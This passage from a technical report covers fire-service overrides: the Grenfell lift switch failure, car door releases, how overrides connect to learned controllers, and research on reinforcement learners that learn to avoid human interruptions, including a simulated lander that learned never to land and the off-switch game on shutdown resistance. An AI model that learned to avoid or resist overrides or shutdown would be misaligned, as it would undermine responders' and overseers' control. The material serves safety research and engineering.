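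Investigators considered two main explanations. One was that dirt had jammed the switch. When engineers tested it in April 2018, it was difficult to operate, and they found the mechanism seized and deformed. In February 2019 experts found what looked like plaster, mortar or sand inside, perhaps half a teaspoonful. But the switch had stayed in the tower for nine months after the fire and had later travelled between laboratories, so nobody could tell when it had jammed. Turning a key left and right a few times freed it. Secrett had used force on the night of the fire, and two experts agreed that reasonable force would probably have cleared the dirt.

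The other explanation was the key. Metal guides inside the switch were bent, which suggested that somebody had used the wrong key or pushed one in too far. The experts tried five keys in the switch:

- Two fitted and worked normally. A forensic locksmith had supplied one, and the other came from eBay.
- Two fitted badly but could work the switch if the user applied enough force. One of these came from retired London Fire Brigade vehicles.
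- One would not turn at all. A firefighter who had removed the key from the switch sent it in about two years later, but he could not be sure it was the same key.

Inside Housing reports that one expert agreed at the hearing that the last key was unusable because its dimensions were so different. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that a key of the wrong size most likely caused the failure. This seems right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because nobody can identify the key Secrett used.

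The Inquiry partly blamed firefighters' habit of buying their own keys. Official replacements could take up to four weeks to arrive, so crews often ordered from Amazon or eBay. But in the tests the eBay key worked, while the one from the brigade's old vehicles fitted badly. The underlying problem, which the Inquiry called "a recipe for disaster", was that neither the switches nor the keys followed a common pattern, so whether a crew could take control depended largely on chance.

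#### Why testing did not find the problem

Until January 2014, the policies of the organisation that managed the tower required its own lift engineer to test the switch every month, but he did not do so regularly, if at all. From February 2014, a maintenance contract required a division of Otis to check the switch monthly. The division's report forms had no space for the result, because not all of the lifts it maintained had such a switch.

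The maintenance engineer told the Inquiry that he specifically remembered testing the switch on 9 May 2017. CCTV footage of the visit that emerged later showed that he had not, and he accepted this. An inspector from another company said that he had tested the switch on 10 April, but his firm recorded only defects, so its records could not distinguish a switch that had passed from one that had not been tested. The Inquiry concluded that regular testing had probably not taken place, though it could not say that poor maintenance caused the failure.

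In the formula, T is the time between tests that people actually carry out, so a contract that requires monthly tests doesn't reduce the chance of failure unless someone does them. If nobody had tested the switch in the 40 months after the Otis contract began, the failure rate assumed earlier would give it about a 14 per cent chance of having failed by the night of the fire.

Even an honest monthly test might have missed the problem. A maintenance engineer whose own key fits can confirm that the switch works, but not that the keys on the fire engine fit. TSSA's checklist for building owners in Ontario begins by confirming that a key is available for each switch, but these are the building's keys. A crew from the local fire station visited Grenfell on 27 March 2017 and might have tried its own key, but so many people were using the lifts that the crew could not test the controls.

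Automatic recall might have helped, but it was not working either. Engineers had installed it in about 2006, and by September 2015 somebody had disconnected it. The Inquiry could not find out who or when. A European rule says that a broken connection must trigger recall. Under that rule, disconnecting it would have sent the lifts to the exit floor and taken them out of service, and residents would have noticed within minutes.

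#### What changed afterwards

The Phase 1 report recommended that the law require owners of high-rise blocks to inspect firefighters' lifts regularly and test the mechanism that lets firefighters take control of them. This led to the Fire Safety (England) Regulations 2022, which apply to residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The person responsible for the building must check firefighters' lifts and evacuation lifts every month, record the results and make them available to residents. If a fault will take more than 24 hours to fix, they must report it to the fire service.

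The interval is the same as in the old maintenance contract, so the improvement comes from the records and the duty to report. LEIA's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2 report* also advises maintenance and inspection companies to add fire switches to their schedules and document the results. The Otis form had no box for the fire switch, so the engineer could omit the check without leaving a blank or making a false entry.

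The Phase 2 report's only recommendation specific to lifts is that the government seek urgent advice from the Building Safety Regulator and the National Fire Chiefs Council on how widespread the problem with keys is and what to do about it. The London Fire Brigade had already told its managers in August 2019 to check every drop key and make sure each fire engine carried the correct pattern. LEIA expects the wider problem to be hard to solve, because old switches remain in use and many manufacturers make the keys. A single pattern, like the standard key in the American code, would make a crew's key much more likely to work, but copies would also be easier to obtain.

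### Car doors that need electricity

Many new cars have electronic door latches. Pressing a button or touching a handle sends a signal, and a small motor releases the latch. A severe crash can cut the car's power, which can stop the latches from working when people need to get out.

A car door needs a latch that holds without power and a mechanical release that also works without power. A fail-safe latch that released whenever the power failed might let the door open at speed or during a crash. The American safety standard for door latches, FMVSS 206, is mainly meant to keep doors shut in a crash so that passengers are not thrown out.

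Some cars have such a release, but passengers may not find it. In November 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, received a petition from the owner of a 2022 Tesla Model 3 that had crashed head-on and caught fire. According to Scientific American's *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (2026), the electronic controls failed and the people inside could not find the manual release, so they had to climb out through a rear window.

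NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing summary of the case, explains that each front door has a lever in front of the window switches. The illustration in the owner's manual shows the lever with no label. The back doors have no mechanical release. NHTSA accepts that a hidden release could trap people in a fire, but it denied the petition in July 2026. It had found only one complaint among about 179,000 cars, about the petitioner's own car, and FMVSS 206 does not specify where to put a release or how to label it.

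Having only one complaint is weak evidence that the doors are safe, because people rarely need the lever and those who die looking for it can't report the problem. Scientific American cites a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation that counted at least 15 deaths in crashes where a Tesla's doors would not open. The count covers more than one model and doesn't show how many people would have lived if the doors had worked, but it suggests that complaints are a poor way to count this kind of failure.

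NHTSA has granted a separate petition to begin work on a rule for all cars, which seems a better approach than investigating one model year. The petitioner wants all cars sold from 2030 to have releases that are obvious to passengers and work after a complete electrical failure. Kurdock, a lawyer at a road safety group, told Scientific American that this date is unlikely because other vehicle safety rules have taken up to 15 years. In May 2026, a House committee passed a bill that would force NHTSA to require accessible mechanical releases inside cars, but neither chamber had passed it by the time of the article.

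A lever inside the car does little for a firefighter outside it. CBT News' *NHTSA opens probe into Tesla Model Y door handle failures* describes a separate investigation, opened in September 2025, into about 174,000 cars whose door handles may stop working when the low-voltage battery fails. NHTSA focused on opening the doors from outside, because the cars have no manual release there and a small child may be unable to use the one inside. A rescuer would then have to break a window or cut the car open.

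China's new standard for car door handles, GB 48001-2026, was approved in January 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Monika, 2026, *China issues mandatory safety standard for automotive door handles*). Michigan Public (2026) reports that people must be able to open the doors mechanically from the outside, even after a battery fire. Mechanical releases inside the car must be visible and unobstructed. In some Teslas, by contrast, passengers in the back have to remove a speaker cover and pull a cable to open the door mechanically.

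China Daily's *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard* (2026) gives full compliance deadlines of January 2028 for newly approved models and January 2029 for already approved models. The rule will affect foreign carmakers that sell in China, and some may decide it is cheaper to fit the same handles everywhere. Cars already on the road will keep their existing doors, so for many years rescue crews will need to know which models they can open by hand.

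## Where an override connects to a learned controller

In a lift with a rule-based controller, fire service is a named mode. An engineer can find it in the program, list the events that start and end it, and test each one. A learned controller may have no such mode, and no single number in its model that an engineer can identify as the response to a fire. Engineers therefore have to choose where to connect the override, and their choice determines how much of the model a responder has to trust.

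### Three places to connect

Suppose a learned controller runs the fans and dampers in an office tower, and a firefighter in the lobby turns a switch to start the exhaust fan on floor 7.

Engineers could wire the switch directly to the fan's starter, so that when a firefighter uses it, the model's commands no longer reach the fan. The firefighter then has to trust the switch, the wiring and the fan, but not the model.

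This design is weak because the model still controls everything else. If a firefighter turns off the exhaust fan on floor 11 and the air there becomes stale, the model may run the supply fan harder, as it would on a working day, and push smoke towards the stairs. An ordinary feedback loop can do the same. The override should therefore cover every fan and damper in the smoke zone.

Engineers could instead connect the switch to an arbiter, a separate component that switches control of the equipment between the model and the override. When the firefighter turns the switch, the arbiter disconnects the model and connects a simple rule-based controller, which opens the damper on floor 7 and starts the fan. The firefighter then relies on the arbiter, the simple controller and any sensors they use. This design fails if the arbiter sticks, or if the simple controller takes over in a state it can't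 handle. For example, if the model has left the damper closed and the simple controller starts the fan before opening it, the pressure could damage the duct.

Finally, the switch could send the model an extra input meaning "fire on floor 7", and engineers would train the model to respond by extracting smoke. The signal passes through the whole model, so the firefighter has to rely on all of it working correctly. The model may respond correctly in thousands of simulated fires and still fail on a combination of readings that was rare in training, such as a fire on a public holiday with half the fans out for repair.

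The main international guidance on this problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It explains that in ordinary safety software, engineers can usually test the protection against each hazard separately. But if they protect against a hazard by adding training examples, they can't be certain how the examples affect the model, and they can't test that protection alone. Adding examples for another hazard may also weaken the first protection.

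Training a model to obey an override command is still useful where no simple controller could do the job. A few rules are enough to bring a lift to the lobby, but not to drive a car around a fire engine on a crowded street, so the model may have to carry out that order itself. Engineers can add a lower-level control that applies the brakes if the car does not comply in time, but this backup can only stop the car.

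### How Simplex switches to a backup

The best-known form of arbiter is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It is one kind of runtime assurance, which means checking a controller's commands while the machine is running instead of relying only on tests beforehand. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the parts: a primary controller that nobody has fully verified, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch. In a typical version they work like this:

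1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would be in a moment later.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the switch discards the command and connects the backup.
5. The backup stays in control until the system meets a condition for returning to the primary controller.

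The check in step 3 is the switching condition. It has to look ahead, because a machine can be within its limits and already be unable to avoid exceeding them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

For a car approaching an obstacle, with a backup that simply brakes, the switching condition is:

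d ≥ v² / (2b)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed, both after the proposed command, and b is the deceleration the brakes can achieve. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the obstacle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and b is 6 metres per second squared. The model proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. That would leave the car 18.5 metres from the obstacle at 15.3 metres per second, but it would then need 19.5 metres to stop. The monitor rejects the command and the backup brakes at once. From 15 metres per second the car needs 18.75 metres to stop, so it stops 1.25 metres short of the obstacle.

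The result depends on the braking figure, b. If a wet road halved b, the car would need 37.5 metres, and the monitor would have switched much too late. Designers therefore add a margin. One common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the set of recoverable states by an amount based on how fast the machine's state can change and the length of a time step. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a more elaborate check for vehicles, in which the monitor calculates everywhere the vehicle could go and switches to the backup if that area overlaps an obstacle or the area another vehicle could reach.

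A weak backup also restricts the model, because the monitor has to intervene early and often if the backup can recover from only a few states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by switching between several backups to suit the situation. They report that the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

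Engineers normally verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification, so that even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one case study, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to a group of F-16 aircraft, but the checks prevented collisions. For an emergency override, a simple backup still seems better, because a responder needs to know what it will do.

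#### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out a runtime assurance framework for aircraft as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe. Under the standard, a monitor disengages the function and starts a recovery function when it detects that the function is not operating correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state.

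*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind a draft of this edition. The draft requires the monitor, switch and recovery function to meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. At every point where the complex function operates, there must also be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or prohibit operation at that point.

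The coverage rule would also be useful in buildings. If smoke control has to start within a minute but a damper takes two minutes to open, a learned ventilation controller should not be allowed to close that damper fully. A fallback has to work safely from whatever state the equipment is in when it takes over, and sometimes the only way to ensure this is to restrict the controller during normal operation.

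#### Where the responder fits in

Runtime assurance has saved lives when the primary controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how its automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

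Here the machine took control from a person, the reverse of an emergency override. But the system also had to let a conscious pilot interrupt the recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, which helped pilots accept the system.

A Simplex monitor detects only the dangers its designers listed, but responders often need an override for something the designers left out. The responder's switch should therefore trigger the backup controller even when the monitor detects nothing wrong. The backup controller must also accept directions, such as a floor number, and not just halt the machine.

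It is harder to decide whether the monitor may reject a responder's command. People can override a system by mistake, as in TR 5469's example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it is going so slowly, not knowing there is black ice on the road. But a monitor with priority over the responder could block a necessary command for a reason that no longer applies. Lift rules set the priority separately for each protection. They require light beams to be disabled but give a mechanic's inspection mode priority over the firefighter's control. This seems better than giving the whole monitor higher or lower priority than the responder.

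### A lift group with a learned dispatcher

In a group of lifts, the dispatcher decides which car answers each call. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet, 2025) describes a dispatcher trained by reinforcement learning for a group of six lifts serving 15 floors at a university in Amsterdam. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from numerical rewards and penalties. This model trained in a simulation based on real button presses from June 2023. It was penalised for every passenger waiting or travelling, and rewarded when a passenger boarded or arrived.

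The model decides only when somebody presses a call button on a landing. Its input is 28 numbers describing the floor and direction of the call, the time, the day of the week, and the position, speed, load and busyness of each lift. None of them indicates a fire. The model chooses which lift or lifts to send, and the floor joins their queues. Each lift then works through its queue under fixed rules, without input from the model.

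Suppose engineers fit this dispatcher in a building with American-style recall, and a smoke detector on floor 9 activates. The signal goes directly to the six car controllers, so recall works even if the dispatcher's computer has crashed. Each controller clears its queue and goes into recall. The landing buttons no longer work, so the model receives no new calls and has none to assign. If a fault causes it to send assignments anyway, the car controllers discard them.

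This protection depends on putting recall in the car controllers. A designer might instead connect the detector to the dispatcher's computer, which would then give every car an ordinary call to the lobby. The cars could stop at other floors on the way, including the one on fire, and a computer crash would prevent recall altogether.

Some learned dispatchers have more control over each lift. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet describe an earlier design by Wan and colleagues in which the model controls whether a moving lift stops at each floor it reaches, and whether a stationary lift goes up, goes down or stays. Engineers would have to block all of these actions during recall and in-car operation. Otherwise the model might stop a crew's lift at a floor the crew had not chosen.

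There seems to be little reason to risk making recall depend on a learned model. The Amsterdam model only assigns calls, yet in simulation it saved about two seconds per passenger, or roughly 10 per cent, compared with a rule-based method that many ThyssenKrupp lifts use. Another version sometimes sent no lift. In normal service, a passenger would then have to wait or press the button again, but if recall depended on the same model, a lift might stay at a burning floor.

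### Ventilation and cooling plants

Learned controllers for heating and cooling have run in real buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments by Luo and colleagues that cut the energy use of cooling systems at two commercial sites by 13 and 9 per cent. The learned model recommended target values, such as temperatures, and the existing controllers applied them. If the model found no action it predicted would be safe, it returned control to the building's existing program.

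Other systems use similar safeguards:

- In a field trial in occupied housing, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a fixed rule blocked any thermostat setting below 17°C, whatever the model's output.
- The controller in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) switches to a rule-based one when all of its own plans are highly uncertain.

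These safeguards are not fire overrides, and a minimum temperature does nothing about smoke. But where a rule-based controller remains in place, an override has a dependable system to connect to.

*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a model that sets chilled-water valves directly every five minutes, within a built-in safety envelope, and continues to learn each night. Chilled water matters little in a fire, but if engineers used the same approach for fans and dampers, a five-minute cycle would be far too slow to respond to smoke. The firefighters' panel would have to control the equipment without waiting for the model.

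In buildings that use BACnet, smoke control commands in slots 1 and 2 outrank all others. A learned controller that writes only to a higher-numbered slot therefore loses control of the fan as soon as a firefighter turns a switch, with no retraining needed. If an installer mistakenly lets the model write to slot 1, its commands will have the same rank as the firefighter's, so tests should check the model's write permissions.

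Google's data centres provide an early documented example of a way for operators to override a learned controller. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that began in 2016 by recommending cooling settings and later controlled the cooling itself. Operators could leave "AI control mode" at any time and return control to the existing on-site rules, according to a Google statement quoted by the technology site 9to5Google. The local control system also checked the model's commands against safety limits.

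Google's system resembles an arbiter with a rule-based backup, and it shows that a large plant can keep such a backup ready. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because the account comes from Google and the plant's own operators used the override. A firefighter arriving at an unfamiliar building would need a much more obvious control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, but this kind of override works the same way however the model learned.

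### Handing control back to the model

After an emergency, the model resumes control in a situation it did not create. Suppose firefighters reset the Amsterdam lifts after a false alarm. All six cars are in the lobby with empty queues, and several hundred people want to go up at once. The model was trained on an ordinary month's traffic, which probably included this combination rarely, if ever. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet also tested their model with heavier traffic than it had trained on. That test is useful, but an ordinary busy morning doesn't begin with every lift in the same place.

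A poor decision by a dispatcher mostly delays people, but a ventilation model could do more harm. After a fire, one floor may be very hot, with soot on its sensors and its dampers in unusual positions. A model trained to save energy might turn off the exhaust fan while smoke remains in the rooms.

Engineers can program a monitor to detect unfamiliar readings and keep the model disconnected until the readings are familiar again. TR 5469 recommends considering such checks, but warns that simple limits on each reading are unlikely to find every gap in the training data. In the lift example, each car is often in the lobby, so every individual reading is normal and only the combination of six cars and a crowd is unusual.

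Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of handing back control. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, while a latched one returns it only after a separate release, which may come from a person. An emergency override should be latched, because otherwise a brief gap in the smoke around a detector could put the lifts back into service during a fire. An unlatched system can also switch rapidly back and forth (chattering), which can wear out equipment.

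A cautious handback might have four steps:

1. An authorised person confirms that the emergency is over and releases the override.
2. A rule-based controller runs the equipment.
3. The model receives live readings and calculates commands, but they do not reach the equipment. An engineer or a monitor checks whether they are reasonable.
4. Once the readings have been normal for a set time, the model takes over from the equipment's current positions, not the ones it last commanded.

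Passengers would lose little time if the Amsterdam dispatcher stayed disconnected until the next morning. If it saves two seconds per passenger and 2,000 people use the lifts during the rest of the day, they would lose about 67 minutes in total. Engineers must also decide whether the model should learn from what happened during the emergency, since interruptions can affect its later behaviour.

### What tests can show

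An override that connects beneath the model is much easier to test, because it does not depend on what the model does. Engineers can replace the dispatcher with a program that sends the worst commands they can think of, then turn the recall key. They can also repeat the test with the dispatcher unplugged.

The number of cases is also small. At each of 15 floors, a lift can be going up, going down or standing still. Without the impossible cases, such as going up from the top floor, there are 43 combinations. Engineers can test every one on a car controller, then repeat the tests with the doors open or the car overloaded.

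If the dispatcher learns recall as a command during training, its response may depend on all six lifts at once. That gives 43⁶, or about 6.3 billion, combinations before counting doors, loads and waiting calls, so engineers can test only a sample. If they run n independent random tests without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that recall fails less than once in 10,000 times, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

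A fast simulator could do that, but the result would apply only to fires like the simulated ones and only to the version of the model that was tested. If the model learned every night, the engineers would have a new version to test every morning.

Monthly tests with a key have a similar limitation. They work well for finding a broken switch, because it usually stays broken until somebody repairs it. But a learned model might pass every monthly test in a quiet building and fail only on the readings a real fire produces.

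A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained two kinds of model to control home heating and cooling. One had 67 per cent fewer comfort violations than rule-based control and passed a formal safety check with a margin of about 2°C. The other produced the 27.6 per cent energy saving they report. Such a proof depends on assumptions about how the building responds to the controller, and a fire could make those assumptions false. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats Simplex as a necessary addition to testing and proof, because neither can guarantee that a system will encounter only what its designers expected.

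TR 5469 classifies AI by its role in a safety function. Level A1 covers AI that can make decisions within a safety-related system, level C covers AI that affects safety indirectly, and level D covers AI separated well enough to have no effect on safety. The table shows where the three designs would probably fit.

| Where the override connects | Probable level | May the model keep learning in service? |
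|---|---|---|
| Beneath the model | D, if the separation is complete | Yes |
| At an arbiter | D, or C if the model affects how often the backup is needed | Only at level D |
| As an input to the model | A1 | No |

Engineers can apply existing safety standards at level D, but at level A1 this depends on how well they can analyse the model. According to the report, there is no known adequate set of methods for the models that are hardest to analyse. A building owner who wants a ventilation model to keep learning every night therefore has a strong reason to connect the firefighters' panel beneath it.

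TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its planned successor, TS 22440, would add requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* (2024) lists it as a working draft in May 2024, with a scope that includes using conventional safety functions to protect systems that contain AI. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles and does not cover lifts or smoke control.

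## How interruptions affect a controller that learns

A learned controller that keeps training in service also learns from emergency stops. If it gets less reward whenever responders stop it in a certain place, it may learn to avoid that place. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it brings a bigger reward. But it rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its job.

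### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own actions, and not as an event in its surroundings. The robot has a policy, π, which is its rule for choosing actions. In state s, the probability that it takes action a becomes:

θ × I(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a|s)

Here I(s) describes when an interruption should start, for example when an operator sends a signal. π_INT is the replacement behaviour, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. θ limits the probability that the robot obeys the interruption.

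A learning method is safely interruptible if the robot's own policy ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold for any rule that triggers interruptions (I) and any policy the robot follows during them (π_INT), with some sequence of interruption probabilities (θ) that rises to 1. The robot still obeys the override, but it learns as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that any policy can be made interruptible this way. The hard part is keeping the interruptions from changing what the robot learns.

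The limit θ means that an emergency override button sometimes does nothing. Orseau and Armstrong need it because a robot that people stop every time in one place never learns what would have happened there. In one schedule that they prove sufficient, θ is 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to that state and c is a constant of at most 1. If c is 1, one press in ten fails after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. Firefighters could not accept these failure rates, though they are fine in a simulator. On a real machine, θ can stay at 1 if responders interrupt only some of the trips, because the other trips provide the missing experience.

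### The two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot can take corridor A or corridor B. In corridor A, continuing to the end earns 10 and stopping on the way earns 2. Corridor B earns 7. Responders force a stop on half the trips through A.

Q-learning and Sarsa are reinforcement learning methods that keep a table estimating the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimate, even if the robot didn't take it. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, including a forced stop.

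Entering corridor A earns nothing in itself, so its value depends on what comes next:

- Sarsa: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is less than 7, so the robot chooses B.
- Q-learning: the larger of 10 and 2, which is 10, so the robot chooses A.

If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward its target, a completed trip raises Sarsa's value for A from 6 to 6.4, and a forced stop lowers it to 5.6. Q-learning's estimate stays at 10 in both cases. If a fraction p of trips are stopped, A is worth 10 − 8p, so Sarsa chooses B only when p exceeds 3/8.

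Sarsa forecasts the robot's reward more accurately. With Q-learning, the robot doesn't steer around responders, but it averages a reward of 6 in corridor A when it could have had 7 in B. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on why responders stopped the robot. After a run of false alarms, it should go back to A. But if responders keep stopping it because a stretcher can't get past, B is the better route. Q-learning won't learn this from the stops, so an engineer would have to close corridor A to the robot or change the rewards.

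A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. After a forced stop, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the stop. In corridor A that action would be "continue", so the estimate rises to 10 once the robot has stopped exploring at random. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, call this version "virtual Sarsa". It shows that interruptions affect ordinary Sarsa because the update uses the forced stop. Earlier researchers had suspected the cause was that Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, learns about the policy it is following, but virtual Sarsa does this too and interruptions don't affect it.

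A learning method that ignores interruptions can also make a robot ignore damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in a small simulation where one tile gives a small reward but makes the robot's later moves partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa took the reward, while ordinary Sarsa avoided the tile. An override and a faulty wheel both make a robot act differently from its policy. Engineers can handle both cases correctly only if they record the override as a replaced action and the fault as a change in the robot's surroundings.

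### What breaks the result

The proof for Q-learning depends on the robot's records and on how much it explores. The rewards in the table are the same as before unless stated otherwise.

| What happens in corridor A | Q-learning's value for A | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Responders stop half the trips, and the record shows "stop" | 10 | A |
| Responders stop half the trips, but the record shows "continue", which the robot had proposed | 6 | B |
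| After each stop the robot finishes its trip, but the customer pays 2 instead of 10 because it is late | 6 | B |
| Responders stop every trip, and all estimates started at zero | 2 | B |

The second row is a logging error that would be easy to make, and Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) found in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that it matters in practice. They tested Rainbow, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. As the theory predicts, interruptions did not affect what it learned, but the researchers first had to change their program so that Rainbow learned from the action carried out instead of the one it had proposed.

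In the third row, the environment imposes the penalty after the robot has resumed control. If the robot's inputs don't record the stop, it can't tell late trips from ordinary trips with low rewards. Adding an input for "stopped on this trip" would fix this by letting the robot learn separate values for late and punctual trips. A penalty that always follows the forced stop itself does no harm, since Q-learning uses only the best available action to estimate future reward.

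Fleets have a similar problem. Suppose responders stop one robot in corridor A and a second robot gets stuck behind it. Nobody has overridden the second robot, so its record shows only that it tried to continue and lost time. It may learn to avoid the corridor even if the first robot doesn't.

The last row shows the effect of limited exploration. The robot has never completed a trip through A, so it hasn't been able to learn that one would earn 10. Random exploration doesn't help if the override cancels every attempt. The theorem also applies only in the long run, so a robot may still have poor estimates after a few dozen trips.

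A more basic difficulty is that the proof assumes a finite number of states, each with its own entries in the table, and a car's camera can produce far too many different images for that. Engineers instead use a neural network, a method called function approximation, which estimates values for situations that weren't in its training from similar ones that were. Training the network on forced stops can therefore also change its estimate for continuing. The proof no longer rules out that it will learn to avoid responders, though it won't necessarily do so.

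Leike and colleagues provide some evidence on neural networks, though only from a simulated warehouse of at most 100 squares. Rainbow did not learn to avoid the interruptions, but A2C, which learns from the actions it takes, did. The researchers had set Rainbow to update from one step at a time, because longer sequences would have made it behave partly like Sarsa. An engineer who chose longer sequences to speed up training could fail to notice that the controller might now learn to avoid interruptions.

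*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that deleting the interrupted trips from the records can mislead the robot too. Suppose a third corridor is clear on half the trips, which earn 10, and crowded on the rest, which earn 0, so its true value is 5. If responders stop the robot whenever there is a crowd and engineers delete those trips, only the 10s remain. The robot then prefers this corridor to B, and responders have to stop it more often than before.

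### Models that are frozen before deployment

A frozen model, whose parameters don't change in service, can't learn from an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong note that engineers can train a controller first and add the override afterwards, so the difficulty arises with controllers that keep learning. But a company may train the next version on records from its frozen models. The controller then learns from interruptions through each update, and the same difficulty arises.

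Production cars already provide records of human takeovers. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 segments in which drivers or safety testers in three Chinese cities took over from an automated driving model. The method treats the six seconds of driving before each takeover as undesirable and looks for a better path, which replaces the recorded one as a training target only if it scores clearly higher. In reconstructions of real traffic scenes, the updated model succeeded 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for the deployed model and 75.3 per cent for one that only imitated the drivers.

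Here the controller is meant to learn to avoid interruptions, which makes sense because most of these takeovers corrected a mistake such as missing a turn. But a police officer may stop a car that is driving well because an ambulance needs the road. If the company files this as an ordinary takeover, the training may mark six seconds of good driving as bad. Ren and colleagues warn that unnecessary takeovers can discourage sound manoeuvres, and their scoring step is meant to limit this. *DRARL* (2025) sorts takeovers by cause and discards those that the surrounding traffic cannot explain. That would probably remove a stop ordered because of a gas leak around the corner, but perhaps not one beside a fire engine. It would be safer to give responders' overrides their own label and leave them out of this kind of training.

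Some methods go further and make avoiding interventions the whole objective. *MILE* (2025) describes earlier work on robots that gives a negative reward wherever a person intervenes and zero everywhere else. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) use a simulated lander and a supervisor who stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A controller trained only to avoid these stops learned never to land. The delivery robot could similarly avoid interventions by staying in its depot. To prevent this, the researchers penalise large departures from an earlier policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task, so that the new policy still attempts to land.

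Research on physical robots also shows how imperfect human interruptions are as training data:

- *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) trained real mobile robots from people's takeovers, with no reward function at all. The robots had to infer what people wanted from when they stepped in and what they did.
- *GAINS* (2026), which includes two tests on real robots, found that people's signals are often late and inconsistent, and used a cautious learning method to allow for this.
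- *UniIntervene++* (2026) trained real robots to need less human control, but kept the human override as a separate safety layer.

*Q-OIL* (2026) found that eight people supervising simulated robots tended to step in when the robot stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only about 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. These studies are good evidence that machines can learn from interruptions, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine in service would learn to avoid responders, because the people interrupting were there to teach or supervise it.

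### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps a learning method from rating the robot's choices lower because of interruptions. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, stresses that this does not solve the general problem of an AI that prevents people from switching it off. A machine that can plan might work out that it will achieve less once it is off, even if nobody has ever interrupted it.

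*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a machine can have a reason to accept being switched off if it is uncertain about what people want. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

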